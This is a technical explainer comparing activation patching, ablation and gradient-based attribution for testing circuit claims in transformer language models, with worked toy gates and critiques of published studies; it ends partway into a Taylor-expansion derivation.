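# Cross-checking circuit findings with activation patching, gradient attribution and ablation

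## Circuits and three ways to measure what a component does

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs in terms of internal parts that a person can examine. Much of this work concerns language models, and much of it consists of circuit claims, in which a researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and argues that a small set of the network's parts produces it. The evidence is mostly causal. The researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and looks at what happens to the output, usually with activation patching, ablation or gradient attribution. These methods are closely related, but they require very different amounts of computation and fail in different ways, so researchers often check a result from one against another.

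### The network as a sum of parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers from input to output. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both kinds of part read the stream, compute something and add the result back in. Leaving out normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in one layer as

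x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the MLP block)

At the last layer, the stream holds the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks. A final matrix turns this sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Because the parts add up, a researcher can remove one term from the sum, or swap it for another, and rerun the rest. But the parts still depend on each other, which causes most of the problems with all three methods. A head in layer 9 reads the output of heads in layer 3 non-linearly, so the effect of changing one term depends on what else is in the stream.

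A component is whatever part the researcher measures as a unit. It may be a head, an MLP block, a single neuron inside that block, or a learned feature (a direction in the activations that a separately trained network extracts). GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used for most published circuits, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It has far more connections than components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

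Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph of components and connections whose behaviour on a task is faithful to the whole model's. A circuit claim therefore means that the listed parts are enough to perform the task, and that the rest could carry the wrong information without much harm to performance. Most papers also describe what each listed part contributes. In practice, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers typically test whether a set of components is enough and don't claim it is the smallest such set. A circuit claim also doesn't cover text unlike the prompts used to support it.

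### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task by dropping the name that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

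Their circuit contains 26 heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Some smaller groups of heads strengthen or counteract this process.

To measure the behaviour, researchers mostly use the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Its average for GPT-2 small on this task is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The average probability of the right name is only 49%, though, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to words that are neither name. The logit difference doesn't depend on those other words, so it is unaffected by a component that raises the logits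 of both names equally. It is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a component's partial contribution changes it roughly in proportion. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, but warn that it can rise because the wrong answer got worse rather than because the right one got better.

Patching needs a second prompt. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs from it in some chosen respect. For the indirect object task there are at least three versions in use:

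- Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer flips to "John" and the logit difference changes sign.
- Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
- Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated ones and keep the grammar.

The choice of prompt pair determines what a patch can detect. In Nanda's pair, both prompts contain a repeated name. A head that signals only that some name is repeated has much the same activation in both, so swapping that activation does almost nothing, however much the model relies on the head. Because the pair flips the correct answer, the logit difference runs from −x to +x, and an intervention that completely broke the corrupted run and left both names with equal logits would score as half a recovery.

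### Exact patching

To patch a component, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores the component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, overwrites the component with the stored value when the computation gets there, lets the later layers recompute, and reads off the logit difference. Write *a* for the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, *a′* for the stored value and *d* = *a′* − *a* for the change. Let M be the logit difference as a function of this one activation, with the rest of the input and computation fixed. The effect of the patch is

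M(a + d) − M(a)

Activation patching is exact in the sense that it runs the network with the new value rather than approximating the effect. Path patching, a finer variant, sends the new value to only one chosen later component, while the other later components still receive the old one.

Patching has two directions. Noising puts the corrupted value into the clean run and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour is restored. Both use the same formula, but M is a different function in each, because the surrounding components start from the clean prompt in noising and from the corrupted one in denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two directions estimate different causal quantities, and that the gap between them is the interaction between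 the component and the rest of the network.

Noising and denoising test two different properties that researchers may attribute to a circuit component. Noising tests whether the component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks when that component alone receives the wrong value. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour returns when that component alone receives the right value in an otherwise corrupted run.

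Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Denoising restores the completion only when applied to the neuron, because its value from the clean run already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes, but it can miss everything upstream.

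The results reverse in the simplest case of redundancy, where either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Noising only one changes nothing, because the other still has its clean value, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. There is no way to leave a hole in the sum, so something has to go in its place, and the three common forms differ in what that is:

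- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero, so *d* = −*a*.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over some reference set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** sets it to the value it takes on some other input.

Each of these is M(a + d) − M(a) again with a different *d*. Zero is the obvious choice, but Wang and colleagues explain that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a kind of constant offset, which makes zero arbitrary and disruptive. Zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. Hanna and colleagues cite the related worry that zeros can lie outside the range the network normally produces, so the network breaks even when the ablated part was unimportant.

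Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which is the information the circuit uses. They also averaged within each template, so that each position kept its grammatical role. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that the average is still an activation that no input produces.

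Ablation is less specific than patching between matched prompts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome", a component may matter because it represents that the text is English, that the sentence states a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the component would impair the model's answer in all three cases. Patching in its activation from "The Louvre is in" has an effect only if the component handles the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations for this reason.

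### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component. Nanda proposed attribution patching to avoid this. The gradient of M at *a*, written ∇M(a), lists how fast the logit difference changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. If M were a straight line between *a* and *a* + *d*, then multiplying each slope by the corresponding change and adding up the products would give the patching effect:

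M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · d

The saving comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, and each further estimate is then a multiplication. Edge attribution patching applies the same method to connections, multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

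Nanda proposed the method as a way to find candidates that exact patching then confirms. He reported that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

A tangent can mislead badly when the curve is flat at one end. Hanna and colleagues draw the case of an activation that sits on a plateau in the clean run. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although moving the activation to its corrupted value would change the output a good deal. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced to score a network's inputs, deal with this by averaging the slope along the whole straight path. With m steps the estimate is

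(1/m) × [∇M(a + d/m) + ∇M(a + 2d/m) + … + ∇M(a + d)] · d

If only this component's activation changes along the path, the result approaches the exact patching effect as the steps get finer, because the average slope times the distance equals the total change (the fundamental theorem of calculus). However, ten steps require ten forward and ten backward passes per head to approximate a number that one patched forward pass gives exactly.

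People who search for circuits use a different calculation under the same name. Hanna and colleagues move the embeddings of the entire prompt from the corrupted to the clean version in five steps, let every activation change with them, and collect gradients for all connections at each step. This takes little compute, but each component is measured while the others also change. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that scores from this kind of joint path include interactions between components and no longer estimate what one head does in isolation.

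### What each measurement costs

The counts below are for one clean prompt and one number for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They include the runs that record the original activations.

| Measurement | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one direction | 146 | 0 |
| Exact patching, both directions | 290 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 145 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 145, plus one per reference prompt | 0 |
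| Resample ablation | 146 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, head by head, 10 steps | 1,442 | 1,440 |
| Integrated gradients, all components together, 5 steps | 7 | 5 |

A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes as long as roughly four forward passes, compared with 146 for exact patching. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports recovering the main heads of the indirect object circuit by exact patching in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, so someone who only wants single-head effects in GPT-2 small has little reason to approximate them.

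Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) explain in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the compute needed for activation patching grows with both the number of components and the number of prompts. Nanda estimated that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching. He called such comparisons somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers or heads first and split up only the ones that matter. Exhaustively patching single neurons or individual connections is still infeasible in a large model. The number of combinations grows even faster. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, and *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) enumerates all of them for ten heads in GPT-2.

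### Faithfulness, and how far the methods are independent

Researchers can propose a circuit from single-component scores, but they need a further test to show that the components work together. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task when the activations of everything outside it are replaced. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their circuit and found a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised score, (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's clean performance, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model on corrupted inputs.

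This test is itself a patching experiment. When the replacements are corrupted values, it noises all the parts outside the circuit at once, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe. Researchers therefore validate a circuit with the same kind of measurement they used to propose it.

The three methods overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Resample ablation is noising with a replacement taken from an input that need not be matched to the clean prompt, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Zero and mean ablation are the same operation with an artificial replacement. Attribution patching estimates the result of exact patching. When the two agree on a head, the researcher learns that the network is close to linear between the two activation values. Their agreement is no evidence that the corrupted prompt was well chosen, because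 both results depend on the same one. Noising and ablation both leave the rest of the network on the clean prompt, so a redundant head can look unimportant in both. Denoising also changes the prompt that the rest of the network runs on, so it is a more informative check on a noising result than ablation is.

Each method also has its own bias. Attribution patching misjudges components whose effect is nonlinear between the two activation values. Zhang and Wang measured its average error on the five most important components at 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Ablation understates the effect of components that have substitutes, such as the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, whose backups take over when the originals are removed. Exact patching correctly measures the effect of the swap it performs, but it takes so much compute that researchers patch one component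 at a time, which can miss components that matter only in combination.

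## Small networks where all three methods can be checked

When two methods disagree about a head in GPT-2 small, nobody has an independent record of what the head contributes. A network small enough to work through by hand avoids this problem. Suppose two components, *a* and *b*, feed one output *y*. On the clean prompt all three equal 1, and on the corrupted prompt all three equal 0. At least three simple rules, or gates, fit this description:

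- OR: y = min(1, a + b), so either input is enough.
- AND: y = ab, so the output needs both inputs.
- SUM: y = (a + b)/2, so each input adds half, whatever the other one does.

### Working through the gates

Noising *a* in the OR gate sets it to 0 while *b* stays at 1, so the output stays at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. Denoising *a* sets it to 1 in a run where *b* is 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The attribution patching estimate depends on where the gradient is taken. At the clean point, *a* + *b* is 2, which is above the level where the output stops rising, so the slope and the estimated effect are both 0. At the corrupted point, both are 1. In the AND gate, the slope with respect to *a* is *b*, which is 1 at the clean point and 0 at the corrupted one.

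The table gives the size of each effect for *a*. The values for *b* are identical.

| Measurement | OR | AND | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising *a* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient estimate from the clean side | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Denoising *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient estimate from the corrupted side | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ablating *a* and *b* together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for *a*, both inputs moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

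Zero ablation of *a* is the same as noising here, because the corrupted value is 0. Mean ablation replaces *a* with its average over the two prompts, 0.5, and gives 0 for OR, 0.5 for AND and 0.25 for SUM.

Each gradient estimate from attribution patching equals the exact patching effect at the same end, because with *b* fixed at 0 or 1, all three gates are straight lines in *a* between 0 and 1. Yet on the OR gate, the clean-side gradient and the single ablation both give zero for *a* and zero for *b*, although these two components produce the whole output. The zero for *a* correctly measures the effect of changing only *a* on the clean prompt, but it doesn't show whether the network uses *a*. Correcting for gradient error can't help, because the exact effect is also zero.

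Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same gate to argue that perturbing one input at a time and taking gradients share this weakness. Philosophers of causation call the problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares it to a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks shatter it. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

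Denoising finds both inputs of the OR gate but misses both inputs of the AND gate. Patching in both directions, noising and denoising, distinguishes all three gates. Comparing the joint ablation with the sum of the two single ablations also works, since the joint effect is 1 for every gate, while the single effects sum to 0 for OR, 2 for AND and 1 for SUM. When there is no matched prompt pair, Mueller recommends approximating the two directions by ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not.

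Integrated gradients avoid the zero on the OR gate, but they give *a* the same score in all three gates. As both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 (a = b = t), the OR gate's slope with respect to *a* is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. The AND gate's slope is t, which also averages to 0.5, and the SUM gate's slope is 0.5 throughout. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves two properties that explain the match. The scores add up to the total change in the output, here 1, and two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal scores. Any gate that treats *a* and *b* alike must therefore give each of them 0.5. The scores divide credit for the output, so they are the same whether the network can do without a component (OR), needs it (AND) or gets exactly half its output from it (SUM).

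In practice people approximate the average with a few steps, which can give AND and OR inputs different scores even though the exact average is the same for both. Five steps from corrupted to clean give 0.4 for each OR input and 0.6 for each AND input. Taking the five steps from clean to corrupted swaps the two numbers.

The shares also depend on the starting point. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the AND gate above, the product of two inputs. Starting from (0, 0), each input gets half. Starting from (1, 0), the second input gets everything because only it changes. In patching, this corresponds to a corrupted prompt that leaves *a* unchanged. Unequal activations also affect the shares. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that for min(x₁, x₂), with values 1 and 3 and a start at zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output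 to the first input. Another rule, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each half. The paper calls a preference between the two rules "somewhat subjective".

### Saturation within one component

Gradients can also fail when a single component pushes the output onto a flat part of its curve. Take y = sigmoid(8a − 4), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. As *a* goes from 0 to 1, *y* rises from 0.018 to 0.982, a change of about 0.96. The slope is 8y(1 − y), which is only 0.14 at a = 1. Attribution patching from the clean run, where a = 1, therefore estimates about a seventh of the actual change.

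The curve is symmetric, so the slope at the corrupted end is also 0.14. Gradient estimates from the two prompts would therefore agree exactly, but both would be wrong. The slope at the midpoint is 2, which would overstate the effect by a factor of two. Integrated gradients with five steps give 0.957, close to the exact value of 0.964.

Exact patching in either direction gives the true 0.96, so a researcher who patches this component catches the error. Exact noising doesn't reveal the error on the OR gate, because there the saturated quantity is the total x = a + b, which is 2 on the clean prompt. Patching the total to 0 would change the output by 1, but swapping *a* alone only moves x to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Patching a larger unit, such as a whole layer instead of one head, can therefore find an effect that doesn't appear when each part is patched alone.

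*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) provides some early evidence that plateaus are common in trained networks. Its experiment gradually raised the brightness of images that the Inception image classifier could recognise, from black to normal. For most images, the output had levelled off by about 20% of normal brightness. The scores before the final conversion to probabilities also levelled off, so the conversion was not the only cause. The paper's hypothesis is that the output flattens only after the network has learned a feature well, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. The experiment concerned pixels, so it doesn't show how often attention heads saturate. If the hypothesis holds for heads, though, the gradient is least reliable for the components that a network has learned best.

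### Which gates each method recovers

Circuit searches do more than score components once, but they can still have the blind spots in the table. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on an OR gate. The test network was a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1, and an MLP block that computed 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) from their outputs x and y, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. ACDC, the paper's own algorithm, tries removing connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. It recovered only one head, because removing whichever head it tried first made the other essential. A gradient-based head score recovered neither. The third method, which learns a mask over the network's parts, recovered one head along with several parts that did nothing.

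Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended the test to AND gates and to ADDER gates, their name for the SUM rule. They ran ACDC, edge attribution patching and a mask-learning method called EdgePruning on toy transformers of the same kind, once with noising and once with denoising. All three methods recovered every input of the ADDER gate with both noising and denoising. With noising they also recovered every input of the AND gate, but ACDC and EdgePruning found only one input of the OR gate and edge attribution patching found none. Denoising reversed the results for AND and OR. These results match the hand calculation, except that a sequential search keeps one of two redundant components, and which one it keeps depends on the search order or the initial mask.

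In a hypothetical model whose output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), a circuit made of A₁, A₂ and A₃ is perfectly faithful, because corrupting A₄ changes nothing while A₃ is intact. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness while missing a redundant component. Chen and colleagues add a second test for this, completeness, which removes the circuit from the full model and checks that the behaviour breaks down. The circuit without A₄ does worse on this test, because A₄ still supplies its part of the output.

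Chen and colleagues then looked for the same gates in GPT-2 small. For each task, they built one circuit by noising and one by denoising, with equal numbers of connections. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on the indirect object task, they removed either one or two connections into the same receiving component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing one OR connection changed them little. Removing two AND connections changed them about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed them much more than removing one.

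Part of that result follows from the labelling, because a connection is labelled OR only if the noising search did not select it. The comparison between one and two removals is more informative. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is too small, ADDER connections that just miss its cut-off are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues tried denoising circuits of 60 to 140 connections against a noising circuit of 100 and settled on equal sizes, where the misclassification scores were acceptable. The outputs of all three gates rise with both inputs, so the scheme cannot represent a component that suppresses another.

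The better evidence for the labels is a pattern that the procedure did not build in. In the indirect object circuit, the OR gates that ACDC found almost always join heads of the same type. For example, several induction heads (heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it) feed one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly join heads with different jobs. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. This fits Mueller's caveat that components with the same effect often add up, so ablating just one still reveals its effect. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

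Chen and colleagues found that combining the two directions made the circuits more complete on all three tasks they tried, with the largest gains for edge attribution patching. Combining them hardly changed faithfulness for ACDC and EdgePruning. They concede that this makes it hard to show directly that the combined circuits are better than existing ones.

### Reversal and sorting

Small trained networks give some idea of whether the problems shown in hand-built gates also occur in trained models. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven whole numbers. Each layer had four heads and an MLP block, for a total of 20 components per model. Ye tested each model on longer lists, choosing a length from 8 to 11 at which it got between 20% and 75% of the lists entirely right. The results cover ten sorting models and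 nine reversal models that differ in their random starting weights.

Ye gave every component a gradient score and an ablation effect, which is the drop in accuracy under mean ablation. On the reversal task, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 across models. On the sorting task it averaged 0.27, with correlations for individual models ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting, so the choice of replacement value explains little of the gap between the tasks.

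Ye uses "Gradient Bloats" for components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" for those that ranked at least six places lower. On the sorting task, 21 of the 35 Bloat heads were in the second layer, and 17 of the 31 Hero heads were in the last. Ablating the Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another, that gradients overrate such circuits, and that the joint damage is 14 times what one would predict from the individual results.

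The factor of 14 is too high. It divides the joint drop by the average single drop, when the prediction from individual results is their sum. By that measure even the SUM gate would score 2, and a sum of ten equal inputs would score 10, with no redundancy in either. Thirty-five heads over ten models is 3.5 per model, so the single drops add up to roughly 11 points. The joint drop is then about four times the sum. (The count covers heads only. If the joint ablation also removed MLP blocks, the factor is smaller.)

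A fourfold excess is still substantial, but the models vary widely. In one, single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint ablation lowered it by 14, which does not suggest redundancy. In another, single ablations raised accuracy by half a point on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. The low single drops also partly result from selection, since a component counts as a Bloat only if its ablation rank is low relative to its gradient rank. The selection did not guarantee the joint drop.

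Accuracy is an awkward measure for this purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can hide real contributors, because removing one of them may not push the model over the threshold. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 2a + 2b − 1 logits, where a and b are 1 when their heads are present and 0 when they are removed. The lead is 3 with both heads, 1 with either head alone and −1 with neither, so the model answers wrongly only when both are gone. Measured by accuracy this is an OR gate, but the heads' contributions to the logits simply add. Ye's test counts a list as correct only if every number is, so some of the excess could come from this threshold. The result also doesn't show that the heads compensate for one another, because Ye did not measure whether some heads change their output when others are removed. An OR gate doesn't require such compensation,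 since removing one input leaves the other unchanged.

### Why redundant heads had large gradients

Redundant components get the highest gradient scores in Ye's result, which seems to contradict the OR gate, where they scored zero. Much of the difference comes from Ye using a different score from attribution patching. Ye's score is the size of the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to a component's weights, averaged over 50 batches and scaled for the number of weights.

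Attribution patching counts slopes only in the direction in which the patch changes the component's output. The norm of a weight gradient counts slopes in every direction, including ones unrelated to replacing the head's output with its average. A head can therefore have a high gradient norm because some small change to its weights would alter the loss, even if removing the head would not.

Ye acknowledges the difference and defends the score as a common guide for pruning, citing *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) among others. But that paper uses a different score from the one Ye tested. It ranks heads by how sensitive the loss is to a mask that scales a head's output. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) writes this sensitivity as the absolute value of the activation times its gradient, which is the magnitude of the attribution-patching estimate for zero ablation.

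The loss also has a slope where the OR gate is flat. In the example with two heads and a lead of 3 logits, removing either head leaves the answer correct, but the loss would still fall a little if the lead grew. Its slope with respect to *a* is about 0.09 in size. On a harder list where the lead is 2a + 2b − 5, or −1, the model answers incorrectly and the slope is 1.46, about fifteen times larger. Such lists contribute most to the gradient score but nothing to the measured drop in accuracy, because ablation can't lower accuracy on a list the model already fails. Ye deliberately chose lengths at which the models fail at least a quarter of the lists. This is a likely reason for the high scores, though Ye's experiments do not isolate it.

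Depth probably matters too. In the sorting models, the average gradient norm of the heads was 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from the first layer to the last, so a typical second-layer head scored more than three times as high as a last-layer one. *NormFormer* (2021) found that earlier layers tend to have larger gradients in transformers that normalise the input to each sublayer, which is the usual design. Ye does not state which design the models used. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* normalises its scores within each layer, and Ye could have tested whether the mismatch remains after doing the same. Depth can't fully explain the mismatch, because the reversal models show a similar decline and their gradient scores track ablation well. The effect of depth would be most misleading on a task whose indispensable heads are late in the network, as they seem to be on sorting.

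The study shows that one gradient-based pruning score and single ablation can rank the same components very differently, and that neither predicted how much accuracy the models would lose when several heads were removed at once. It doesn't establish that attribution patching overrates redundant heads. Ye also reports a preliminary check against activation patching on one sorting model, with a correlation of −0.445 between the gradient and patching rankings. This figure is hard to interpret because Ye doesn't give the direction of the patch, which can determine whether the exact effect of a redundant component is 0 or 1.

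The spread between Ye's models may reflect real differences in what they learned. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to sort lists of a fixed length. All the models they compared sorted such lists perfectly, but fell into two groups depending on their starting weights. Removing the second attention layer left one group's accuracy unchanged and reduced the other's to about zero. Averaging over both groups would suggest that the layer is moderately important, which is not true of any of the models.

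Redundancy also varied between inputs to the same model. Gatmiry and colleagues found that in most models that relied on the second attention layer, removing it did no harm when the next number in sorted order was exactly one higher than the current one. The first layer could handle those cases alone. The model needed the second layer for larger gaps, so a single ablation score for that layer depends on how often the sorted test lists contain gaps of one.

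## Attribution patching compared with exact patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of an exact patch, so testing it in a trained network only requires computing both numbers for the same components and prompts and comparing them. The sorting models couldn't provide this test because Ye's gradient score was a different quantity. Since 2023, researchers have run the comparison on connections, attention heads and single neurons, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

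### An early comparison on connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and compared it with exact patching on a model small enough to patch every connection. The model was a four-layer attention-only transformer completing Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's arguments. The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated, with an R² of 0.27.

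The fitted line's slope of 0.531 doesn't alone support Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. When two sets of scores are weakly correlated, a least-squares line is shallow whichever set goes on the vertical axis, and the two possible slopes multiply to R², which is 0.27 here. Swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51, and the same reasoning would imply that attribution patching makes effects look about half as large as they are.

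Syed and colleagues' better evidence for overestimation comes from three connections with especially large errors. They recorded the logit difference as they gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The curve started steeply and then flattened, so the slope at the clean end overstated the total change. Some of these connections start at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input, which could explain the bend. Despite such errors, the same scores recovered published circuits well, a task in which only the ranking of the connections matters.

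Attribution patching fails completely when the output measure is KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum on the unaltered run. Every gradient is zero there, so attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero. The logit difference avoids this problem because it has no such minimum on the unaltered run.

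### Two ways to miss an important component

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching on open Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Like Nanda, they used the estimates to rank components and patched only the top ones exactly. This method wastes one run on each unimportant component with a high estimate, but it never tests important components with low estimates. They therefore looked for these false negatives and found two common causes.

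One is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, like the sigmoid plateau described earlier. Suppose a head puts 99% of its attention on one token in the clean run, and patching that token's key lowers this to 50%. Extrapolating from the slope at the clean end gives a fall to only about 94%.

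Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key. They use the gradient only from the attention weights onward:

estimate = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · (gradient of M with respect to the attention weights)

Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

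Their remedy, GradDrop, makes one estimate per layer, each using a separate backward pass that blocks the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values, with a small rescaling. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.00 uncancelled. If the model has 12 layers and one of them carries the whole indirect effect, the final score is about 0.09. That may be enough to get the component selected for exact patching, but it is nearly twice the true effect. GradDrop can improve a ranking without giving an accurate estimate of the patch's effect.

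AtP* combines both fixes. In a test on Pythia-12B, the prompt was "City: Barcelona, Country:" and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. Most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax fix. GradDrop helped most with three neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

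The missed components were a small minority. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompts, so GradDrop has less to correct after averaging over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues suggest the full method for a single pair. For many pairs, they suggest the softmax fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Neither fix guarantees that nothing important is missing, so the paper adds a check based on random subsets. The researcher patches many randomly chosen sets of components, one set per run. For each component, the researcher then compares the average effect of the sets that include it with the average effect of the sets that don't. If effects simply add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and each run provides information about every component. A statistical test uses these differences to set an upper bound on the effect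 of any component outside the top of the ranking. In the paper's example, the top group contained 1,024 components.

The check relies on effects being roughly additive. In the OR gate, where noising one input alone does nothing, noising a random set changes the output only if the set contains both inputs. If each input enters a set with probability p, the difference for *a* is p instead of zero. Kramár and colleagues treat such deviations as bias because they want to estimate the effect of a single patch. But the deviation also indicates redundancy, which a single patch can't detect.

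They compared rankings but did not report how closely the estimated magnitudes matched the exact ones. Zhang and Wang examined that question in 2026.

### Adding the curvature

Attribution patching uses the first term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope, its curvature and higher-order terms. For a component with activation *a* and change *d*,

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder

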